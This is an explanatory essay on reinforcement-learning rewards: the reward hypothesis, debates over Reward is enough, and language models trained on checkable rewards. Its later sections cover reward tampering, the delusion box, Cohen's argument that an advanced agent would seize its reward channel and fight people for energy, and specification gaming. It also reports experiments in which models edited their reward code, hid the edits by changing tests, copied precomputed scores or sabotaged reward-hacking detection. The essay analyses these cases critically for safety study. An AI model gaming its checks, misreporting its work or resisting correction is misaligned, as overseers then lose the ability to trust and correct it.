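This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The two-room task breaks the fifth condition because blue is the better second press after red but the worse one after blue. Discounting can't produce this reversal, because multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't reverse its sign.

Preferences that include a limit on an average can violate a different condition. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants to maximise income while keeping average energy use at or below 10 units. Plan A uses 10 units and earns 4, while plan B uses 12 and earns 6, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or a third plan that uses 6 units and earns 1. With A, the robot uses 8 units and earns 2.5 on average. With B, it uses 9 units, which is within the limit, and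 earns 3.5, so the owner now prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity. The theorem doesn't establish whether the owner is irrational or the condition is too strict.

Some goals that are obviously relevant to safety are also awkward to express as rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) examines three classes of these goals. Modal tasks, such as never entering a place from which the agent couldn't return, concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

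The reward hypothesis holds for most practical purposes if designers let the reward depend on past events. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable reward exists. Finding that reward can still be hard, and most of the trouble engineers have had with rewards comes from writing down the wrong one.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that simple goals can require complicated behaviour. One example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell dirty plates from clean ones, and might also need language and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess. In each case one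 goal explains why the agent needs all these abilities and how they fit together.

*Reward is enough* argues that the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earned 1 point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually start a company. This resembles Legg and Hutter's separation of ability from purpose, since very different rewards would lead to similar abilities.

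"Reward is enough" also argues that copying people would probably not be enough for general intelligence. Many recordings of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that learns by acting can find gaps in its own knowledge and try things nobody has recorded.

Critics replied within weeks. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless and said the paper supported it by repetition. He had a point about the central hypothesis. If getting much reward in an environment requires memory, then an agent that gets a lot of reward there must have a memory, and no experiment could show otherwise. The paper also includes the conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence,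 which could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need, and much of the later evidence concerns that question.

### One number or several

*Reward is enough* assumes that the reward is a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that an intelligent agent has to balance several objectives and should receive a separate reward for each.

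Their mathematical objection is to combining objectives in a weighted sum, which is the usual method. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. Many people would choose the third. With equal weights of one half, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight from one objective to the other raises one of the first two totals above 5 and leaves the third at 4, so no weighted sum selects the third policy.

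A single number can still do so if it isn't a weighted sum. The designer could reward the robot at the end of the trip with the lower of its two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. That reward arrives late and depends on the whole trip, so it is harder to learn from. The objection therefore applies more to simple formulas than to single rewards in general.

Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical argument about what happens when an owner's priorities change. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adjust almost at once, whereas one that has learned only from their sum has to learn again. Sutton's own Horde system had taken a similar approach, with many small learners each predicting a different signal.

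They also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, whose importance varies with circumstances. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals don't pursue that as a single goal. This is good evidence about how animals work, though it doesn't rule out a single reward in principle. *Reward is enough* counts the body as part of the environment, so food can bring more reward when the stomach is empty.

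"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. It expresses concern that "Reward Is Enough" calls for the development of AGI without acknowledging the danger. It proposes an agent that learns policies for many possible trade-offs, lets a person choose among them, and stops or asks for help when it meets a trade-off it has never had to make. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, the system might never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The paper concedes that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers anyway. An agent with many objectives can also still do great harm if its designers leave out one that it needs.

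*Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects reward maximisation both as an explanation of intelligence and as a basis for building safe agents.

### OpenAI's Universe

OpenAI had already run something like a test of the practical conjecture. Its *Universe* (2016) announced a platform that let one agent use any computer program the way a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The company wanted a single agent to carry its experience from one task to the next, which DeepMind's Atari agents couldn't do. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that learned from many domains and applied their experience to new problems.

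The first release included 1,000 browser games, but only 100 of them had reward functions. Researchers using Atari games could read the score from the console's memory, but these browser games all stored it differently, so OpenAI trained a separate neural network to read it off the screen. The release also included 80 small web tasks, from clicking a button to answering an email in a simulated inbox. An agent learned a very fast version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. On some of the web tasks, however, agents rarely found any reward by trial and error, and succeeded only by imitating recordings of people.

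OpenAI later deprecated Universe in favour of Gym Retro, a library of about 1,000 classic video games. It archived Gym Retro in May 2026. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, called the whole period of training agents on games a "misstep". He said that an agent that starts by pressing keys at random gets too little reward to learn from, however much computing power it uses. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, whose training has already covered concepts such as buttons and emails.

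This is one participant's view in hindsight, but it fits what OpenAI reported in 2016. Universe offered plenty of varied tasks, but the agents couldn't get started on many of them without human examples.

### XLand and Gato

DeepMind got further with a world it designed for the purpose. In July 2021, two months after the journal accepted *Reward is enough*, its Open-Ended Learning Team described agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of blocks, ramps and coloured objects. Software generated the landscapes and the goals, such as holding a purple sphere or keeping an opponent out of sight, and kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent trained for 200 billion steps.

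Unlike DQN, the XLand agents made at least some progress on almost all the test games, which they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. On unfamiliar tasks they often experimented, moving objects around until something worked. These results support the idea that varied experience of reward can produce general behaviour, although the agents' abilities were limited to XLand. They are weaker support for the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* that one reward in one complex world would suffice, because the XLand team supplied millions of tasks, each with its own reward.

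DeepMind's Gato, introduced in May 2022, was trained without reward but covered a much wider range of tasks than the XLand agents. Its single network, with about 1.2 billion weights, could play games, caption images, chat and control robots. The researchers turned text, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next in recordings of expert behaviour. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

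Reinforcement learning still contributed to Gato, since many of the experts it copied were agents that had each learned one task from reward. But Gato's generality came from imitation and from training one network on all the tasks. It seldom did better than the experts it copied, as *Reward is enough* would predict.

### Language models overtake, then reward returns

By then language models were by far the most general AI systems. They learn first by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, which involves no reward and no action. *Reward is enough* had acknowledged this method's early success but predicted that language "in its full richness" would come from pursuing reward. In practice, most of the models' ability came from predicting text. Developers then used a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning, based on people's preferences between answers, to make the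 models useful as assistants.

Reward played a larger part again once researchers applied it to problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this type, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in a paper on its model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, began as an ordinary language model and was then trained with rewards but no worked solutions. It wrote out its reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded it when the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward for putting answers in the right format.

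The algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving format aside, if the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

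During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The model's reasoning grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, though this training included no examples of how to do so. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, partly on examples of clear reasoning.

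The formula also explains why this worked when Universe didn't. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A network with random weights would fail every time, but a model trained on a large part of the internet gets some hard problems right by luck or by a partly remembered method, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

Researchers dispute how much learning from reward adds to a language model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training, giving them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.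 Researchers at Nvidia responded that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never found. Both studies used fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

Leading developers now train their models this way on mathematics, software and long tasks that involve using a computer. Public figures for how much computing power this takes are poor. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports Sutskever as saying that companies now use more computing power on reinforcement learning than on the initial training, but he was relying on what people said on Twitter. He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses. One reason is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words, and only about 0.08 bits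 if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In the initial training, the model predicts text and is corrected at every word.

Checkable rewards bring back an old problem as well, because a model can learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

Learning from reward alone has not so far produced general intelligence, and much of the recent progress has come from systems that learned from human text first and from reward afterwards. This doesn't refute *Reward is enough* in principle, since evolution produced general intelligence without human text. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and the paper's practical conjecture depended on finding a much faster way.

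### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think the reliance on human text is temporary. Their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that AI was running out of high-quality human data and that further progress would come from agents learning through their own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It scored at silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

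Outside mathematics, an agent of this kind needs a source of reward. Silver and Sutton proposed using measurements from the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, and letting the user decide which of them count. They didn't want people to rate each action in advance, because raters can't recognise a good idea they don't understand. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward for the agent to learn to maximise, while the user's feedback adjusted the network. Someone who wanted to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user complained of exhaustion, the network would give more weight to sleep.

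In the essay, Silver and Sutton offer this as a partial answer to the paperclip problem. If people showed concern about what an agent was doing, the system could change the reward before the damage became serious. Another safeguard they mention is that experiments in the physical world take time, so an agent that had to run drug trials couldn't improve overnight. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in an agent that worked alone for long periods, and that an agent that had moved away from human ways of thinking might be harder to understand.

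Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argued that an agent trained to earn a user's approval would have no reason to care about the user's welfare except to get approval, and that deceiving or manipulating the user could work better. Engineers who catch a weak agent doing this can correct the reward and try again. An agent that understood its situation would have a motive to prevent the correction, since a new reward would make it pursue something else, and it could behave well until it was able to do so.

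Byrnes is right that the plan has a gap, because adjusting the reward in response to human concern works only if people notice the problem and can still act on it. His stronger conclusion, that such an agent would be ruthless by default, depends on how closely a trained agent's aims follow its reward. Silver and Sutton don't address that open question in their few paragraphs on safety.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

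Investors have backed the idea on a large scale, though their money isn't evidence that it will work. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and in 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, the first stage of outside funding. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a valuation of $5 billion and says the company aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing systems. In September 2026 the company named six people as co-founders, including Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on XLand.

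Sutton's venture, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK, a design he presented in 2025. The name stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a policy with a rule for when to stop. An OaK agent would identify features of its experience that seemed useful, learn an option for bringing each one about, and plan using its predictions of where the options lead. Planning would give the agent a use for its many predictions, which Horde did not have for its own. Sutton wants the agent to learn all of this after it is switched on, with no store of human knowledge. He has said that some of the parts don't exist yet, including a neural network that can keep learning reliably for as long as it runs.

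The two founders see the stakes differently from many AI safety researchers, Sutton more so than Silver. In talks and interviews since 2023, Sutton has argued that people will eventually hand over to AI successors, that nobody can prevent this, and that it needn't be bad. He compares it to raising children, who should have good values but whose parents shouldn't try to control their lives. Someone with this view has less reason to treat an agent's independence as a design fault. Silver has publicly emphasised the discoveries such agents might make, although his essay with Sutton assumes that people should be able to change an agent's goals.

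## Agents that interfere with their own reward

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as a number from some physical process, such as a sensor, a person at a keyboard or a few lines of code. An agent that maximises this number can increase it by doing the task or by taking control of the process. Researchers call interference with this process reward tampering. It is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

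The worry is older than DeepMind. It is nicknamed wireheading, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected their food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Hutter discussed the problem in his 2005 book on AIXI, his ideal reward-maximising agent. According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of learning what its users were trying to teach it. In 2011 two researchers formalised the idea mathematically and found that it applied to more than reward.

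### The delusion box

Mark Ring was at Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano and Laurent Orseau, who later joined DeepMind, was at an agricultural research institute in Paris when they wrote *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper describes a hypothetical device that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At first the device passes everything through unchanged, but with every action the agent can also send it a small program that rewrites the next observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different aims, would use the device to fool themselves.

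The reward-seeking agent would use the box. Its reward is part of what it observes, so it would program the box to report 1, the maximum, at every step. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work and believes with probability P that the box exists. Trying the box gives an expected average reward of at least P. Honest work gives at most 0.5 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected average is at most 1 − 0.5P. Trying the box is therefore better once P exceeds two thirds. An agent that already averages 0.9 from honest work might wait until it is about 91% sure the box exists, but it can become that sure by exploring.

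The goal-seeking agent, which tries to reach a particular goal as soon as possible, would also use the box, because it can only judge from its observations whether it has reached the goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real task takes ten steps but three forged observations are enough to show success, using the box is worth 2⁻³ and doing the task is worth 2⁻¹⁰, which is 128 times less. The agent will therefore try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

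An agent that seeks to predict its next observation correctly would program the box to show it something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, because it might make mistakes predicting the real world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent would stop using the box. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, and it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that this early version is easily distracted by noise, because random events are always unpredictable. A later version seeks information that distinguishes one theory from another, which pure noise can't provide. Both versions are useful to their owner only when the owner wants the same knowledge.

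Ring and Orseau compare the box to a drug, but note that it affects agents differently. The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the world accurately and plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can also alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because once the box guarantees full reward, only a change to the agent's code can reduce it.

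These results won a prize for AGI theory in 2011. They rest mostly on what Ring and Orseau call arguments rather than full proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to know about the box. But they show that the problem can arise whenever an agent judges its success by observations it can control, not only when it seeks reward.

### Moving the goal out of the signal

Two early repairs tried to give agents goals that concern the world itself. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't know exactly what it should value. As *value learning* explains, he objected that an agent built to maximise reward could pursue rewards at the expense of what people valued. His agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores how good a whole history of events is. It changes their probabilities as evidence comes in and values a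 possible future as follows:

value = Σ P(U | history) × U(history)

Here U is one of the utility functions, and P(U | history) is the probability the agent would assign to U after that history. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone can always reach the home but reaches the workplace only half the time. If the customer asks for delivery to the workplace, the drone expects a score of 0.5. If it could forge a request for home delivery and then treat that request as genuine, it would expect a score of 1.

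A well-designed drone gains nothing from this, because a message it wrote itself is not evidence of what the customer wants. The safety of Dewey's agent therefore depends on the rule it uses to interpret evidence, and most of the difficulty is in writing that rule. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applied a related idea to reward. Its agent treats the observed reward as evidence of its owner's values, and a constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to distort that evidence.

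Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, began with the example of his own dogs. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting happily in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. He was judging the state of the world by a mental model, which he wanted to keep accurate. He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model.

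In his main example, an agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden switch. The switch follows a pattern that the agent can work out from two other switches it can see, but the pattern has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. The agent could use a delusion box to choose what it sees, but then it would lose track of the pattern. After 70 steps, the chance that no slip has occurred is only about 49.5%. The agent predicts it would score fewer points this way, so it doesn't use the box.

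Hibbard admits that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents is safe. Without slips, the agent would have no need to keep watching after learning the pattern. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has a model to attach it to, so an instruction to keep John Smith healthy works only if the agent's model comes to contain something that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". The model must be accurate too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

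An agent might also rewrite its reward function, the formula that calculates its reward. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend that an agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a factory robot's reward function counts the parts it assembles. A plan to rewrite that function and then do nothing would score zero under the current function because it would produce no parts. The robot therefore has no motive to rewrite the function, but it still has a motive to feed it false information, which needs a separate remedy such as Hibbard's.

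### One faulty tile

The delusion box is a device for studying ideal agents. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg (2017) studied the same problem in a form that also covers ordinary bugs and broken sensors. In their model, every situation has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

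They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. In one version, four good tiles give a reward of 0.9, which the agent observes correctly. On one faulty tile, the agent observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is 0. The other 20 tiles give 0.1. The agent can move or stay put, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying on a good tile forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while staying on the faulty tile appears to be worth 10. An agent that learns these values accurately will therefore settle on the faulty tile. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009.

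Everitt and colleagues proved that even a cleverer agent can't work out which tile is faulty without some assumption about the faults. Suppose the household robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking a cake. Its sensor may be accurate, or it may reverse everything, so that the shower is really worth 0 and the cake 0.8. The robot would observe the same rewards in both cases. Across the two cases, the shower is worth 1 + 0 and the cake 0.2 + 0.8, so neither choice is better overall. More generally, they proved that if every kind of fault is possible, the largest loss that any agent risks is at least half of what the worst possible agent risks.

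Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can lose nearly all the available reward even under quite favourable assumptions. Their agent uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, and they constructed a set of worlds with plenty of good states and at most two faulty ones. With 25 states that might be faulty, the agent can lose 96% of the reward. It can't check the state that looks best, so it has to trust its prior beliefs.

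One remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent, an idea from the safety researcher Jessica Taylor, finds all the options above some threshold and picks one at random. On the grid, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the good tiles and the faulty one. With four good tiles, an even choice among the five gives an average true reward of 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72. Everitt and colleagues tried three thresholds:

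| Good tiles | True reward expected from an even choice | Quantilising agent, measured | Q-learning, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.009 |

The method works well when good options greatly outnumber faulty ones, but with one good tile it did worse than an even choice. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that happens to pick the faulty tile stays there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the general version of their agent needs too much computation to run in practice. Simply adding randomness to Q-learning helped much less, with a true reward of at most 0.11.

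Richer feedback is a better remedy where people can provide it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a faulty state gives a high reading, the agent has no other reading to check it against. Suppose the agent observes a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in another, and knows that at most one of them has a faulty sensor. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead ask about both states from either one, and gets the answers 0 and 1 each time, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both sensors to be faulty.

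More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can check it from a place known to be reliable, or from enough places that the correct reports must outnumber the faulty ones. If up to three places could be faulty, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be right. The household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. This helps if the robot's sensors are faulty, but not if the person is wrong too. The model also assumes that the faults stay the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that creates new faults by building its own delusion box.

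### Would an advanced agent tamper?

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Hutter and Michael Osborne on the most detailed argument that advanced agents would interfere with their own reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) rests on six assumptions. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box solves the designers' problem of specifying what they want, but the agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so either could explain them.

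Cohen and his colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person can. If so, it will think of both explanations. This assumption is modest for an agent that can outperform people at most tasks, provided the agent is trying to maximise reward. A trained agent may not be trying to do that.

They also assume that the agent isn't strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended. Cohen concedes that an agent that had only played chess probably would be, since "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that includes a computer and its memory. He expects agents that work in the real world to know about cameras and computers, and therefore to take the physical explanation seriously. This is a plausible claim about how future systems will generalise, but the argument offers no way to measure the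 bias.

The agent can test the two explanations by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that the agent will rationally weigh what it could gain and lose by testing, and that it would lose little. Suppose the box shows 0.5, the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance, and it would lose at most one step's reward by testing. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can double its reward from then on. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50, against a loss of up to 0.5. With ten steps left, the expected gain is about 0.05, so the test isn't worthwhile.

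These two assumptions are the easiest for designers to break. An agent that cares only about the near future has little to gain from the test, while a very cautious one may avoid it because it can't rule out a bad result. An agent that stops learning before release can't learn from the test. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses short-sighted agents, risk-averse agents and agents that imitate people. The difficulty is that companies want agents that carry out long projects and learn as they go.

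The argument also requires that tampering be possible. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that if nobody can give a theoretical reason why an agent couldn't do something, then an agent with enough different actions available probably could. This is a strong assumption, because there may be obstacles nobody has thought of. Cohen has designed a system meant to violate it, in which the agent and its human operator stay in a sealed room until each task ends.

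The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest if winning is possible. Combined with the others, it implies that tampering would be catastrophic. An agent that has covered the camera with a 1 still has reason to keep the 1 there, and it can always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or people trying to take the camera back. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would eventually leave no energy for people to live on.

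That last step needs an agent with both an extremely long horizon and the power to win such a conflict. An agent that discounts the future heavily might take only modest steps to protect its reward. If the assumptions all hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid, and the paper is useful because it shows designers which assumptions they could break. As the podcast's host rightly stressed, this is one specific story of how AI might go wrong, and there are many other reasons to worry.

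### A proposal to ban some agents

Cohen took the argument to policymakers with a different group of colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, extended the argument from reinforcement learning to any agent that plans over a long period far more effectively than people. The group's central rule is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind. Cohen and colleagues also propose strict controls on the resources needed to build them, supported by mandatory reporting.

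They recommend a ban because they doubt that safety tests would work. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes the dilemma. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to. If they don't, a capable agent may behave well because it realises it can't escape.

This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. The proposal's weak point is the word "sufficiently", because regulators would have to recognise a dangerous level of ability before anyone built the agent. *Position* (2025) suggests regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Officials could observe these sequences more directly, but only once an agent exists.

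### Tampering by trained models

Simple learning agents have learned to exploit something very like the delusion box. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, includes a garden where an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. One tile makes every tomato look watered, and standard deep reinforcement learning agents learned to stay on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these environments with language models.

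Anthropic ran the first well-known experiment on whether a language model would tamper with its own reward, and published it in June 2024 as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in progressively worse ways. For example, it could flatter a user's political views, or alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished a job. They then gave it an ordinary request in a setting where it could also edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model hadn't been trained on that final task.

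The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those cases, it also changed the code's tests to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of cheating tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 times expected at the first model's rate. Training the first model to stop cheating on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

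The rate was very low, and the researchers had designed the earlier tasks to reward cheating. The more important finding is that the habit spread from mild cheating to a kind that nobody had trained. This route to tampering also differs from the one in Cohen's argument, which relies on an agent that works out where its reward comes from.

Later models have tampered without such a carefully arranged series. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR described a run in which it had asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program. The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and disabled a step that the timer relied on. METR found some form of reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the entire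 scoring program in the first set. That fits the theory, since an agent can interfere with its reward more easily if it can see where the reward comes from.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any test could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

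None of these experiments shows that a model tampers because it values reward for its own sake. It may only have learned that certain tricks make tests pass. The difference could affect how it behaves in a new situation, where only a model that seeks reward would look for an unfamiliar way to control its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to measure reward-seeking directly, using models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately made to hack their rewards.

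## High scores earned in unintended ways

An agent can also get a high reward without doing its task or interfering with the process that produces the reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside whenever the arm wasn't touching the block. Lifting one block onto another is difficult, so the robot turned the red block upside down, which raised its underside. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Specification gaming* to illustrate the term, which means satisfying the reward as written while defeating its purpose.

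### Gaming, tampering, error and ingenuity

In the Lego experiment, the sensors and the reward calculation worked as the researchers had designed them. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with them. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a traffic system imagined by Krakovna and colleagues that earns reward by satisfying its users. It could give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The distinction is still useful, because a better description of the task would have prevented the Lego trick, but no description helps once an agent controls the computer that stores it.

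A robot that flips the block gets a high reward, so training reinforces the flip and the designer cannot see from the score that the robot has failed. Dropping the block is a more obvious error because it earns a low reward, which alerts the designer and causes training to discourage the behaviour.

AlphaGo's move 37 resembles the flipped block more than the dropped one, since it also surprised people and came from a search for whatever scored well. Krakovna and colleagues place the move and the flipped block on one spectrum, according to how correct the specification was, but admit that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. The judgment can even depend on what the task is for, since someone who uses Atari games only to compare learning algorithms may regard a loophole as a legitimate discovery, but someone who needs the blocks stacked will not.

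Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is gaming its reward. The closest thing to an independent test is a second measure that isn't used in training, such as whether the red block ends up on the blue one. If the reward rises and the second measure doesn't, the agent is gaming the reward. AlphaGo easily passes this test because it was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted. But people have to write the second measure too, and it can miss possibilities they didn't think of.

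### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in experiments with its Universe platform. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

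The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the score gap is weak evidence about who was better at collecting points.

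A calculation with invented numbers shows why circling pays. Suppose the course has 25 targets worth 100 points each, and a boat that hits them all finishes in 100 seconds. In the lagoon, a boat hits three targets every ten seconds. In the same 100 seconds they earn:

- finishing: 25 × 100 = 2,500
- circling: 10 × 3 × 100 = 3,000

If the targets didn't reappear, the boat could earn only 300 points in the lagoon. A bonus of more than 500 points for finishing would also solve the problem, but only if the run ended after 100 seconds. If the boat could circle for 200 seconds, it would earn 6,000 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 3,500.

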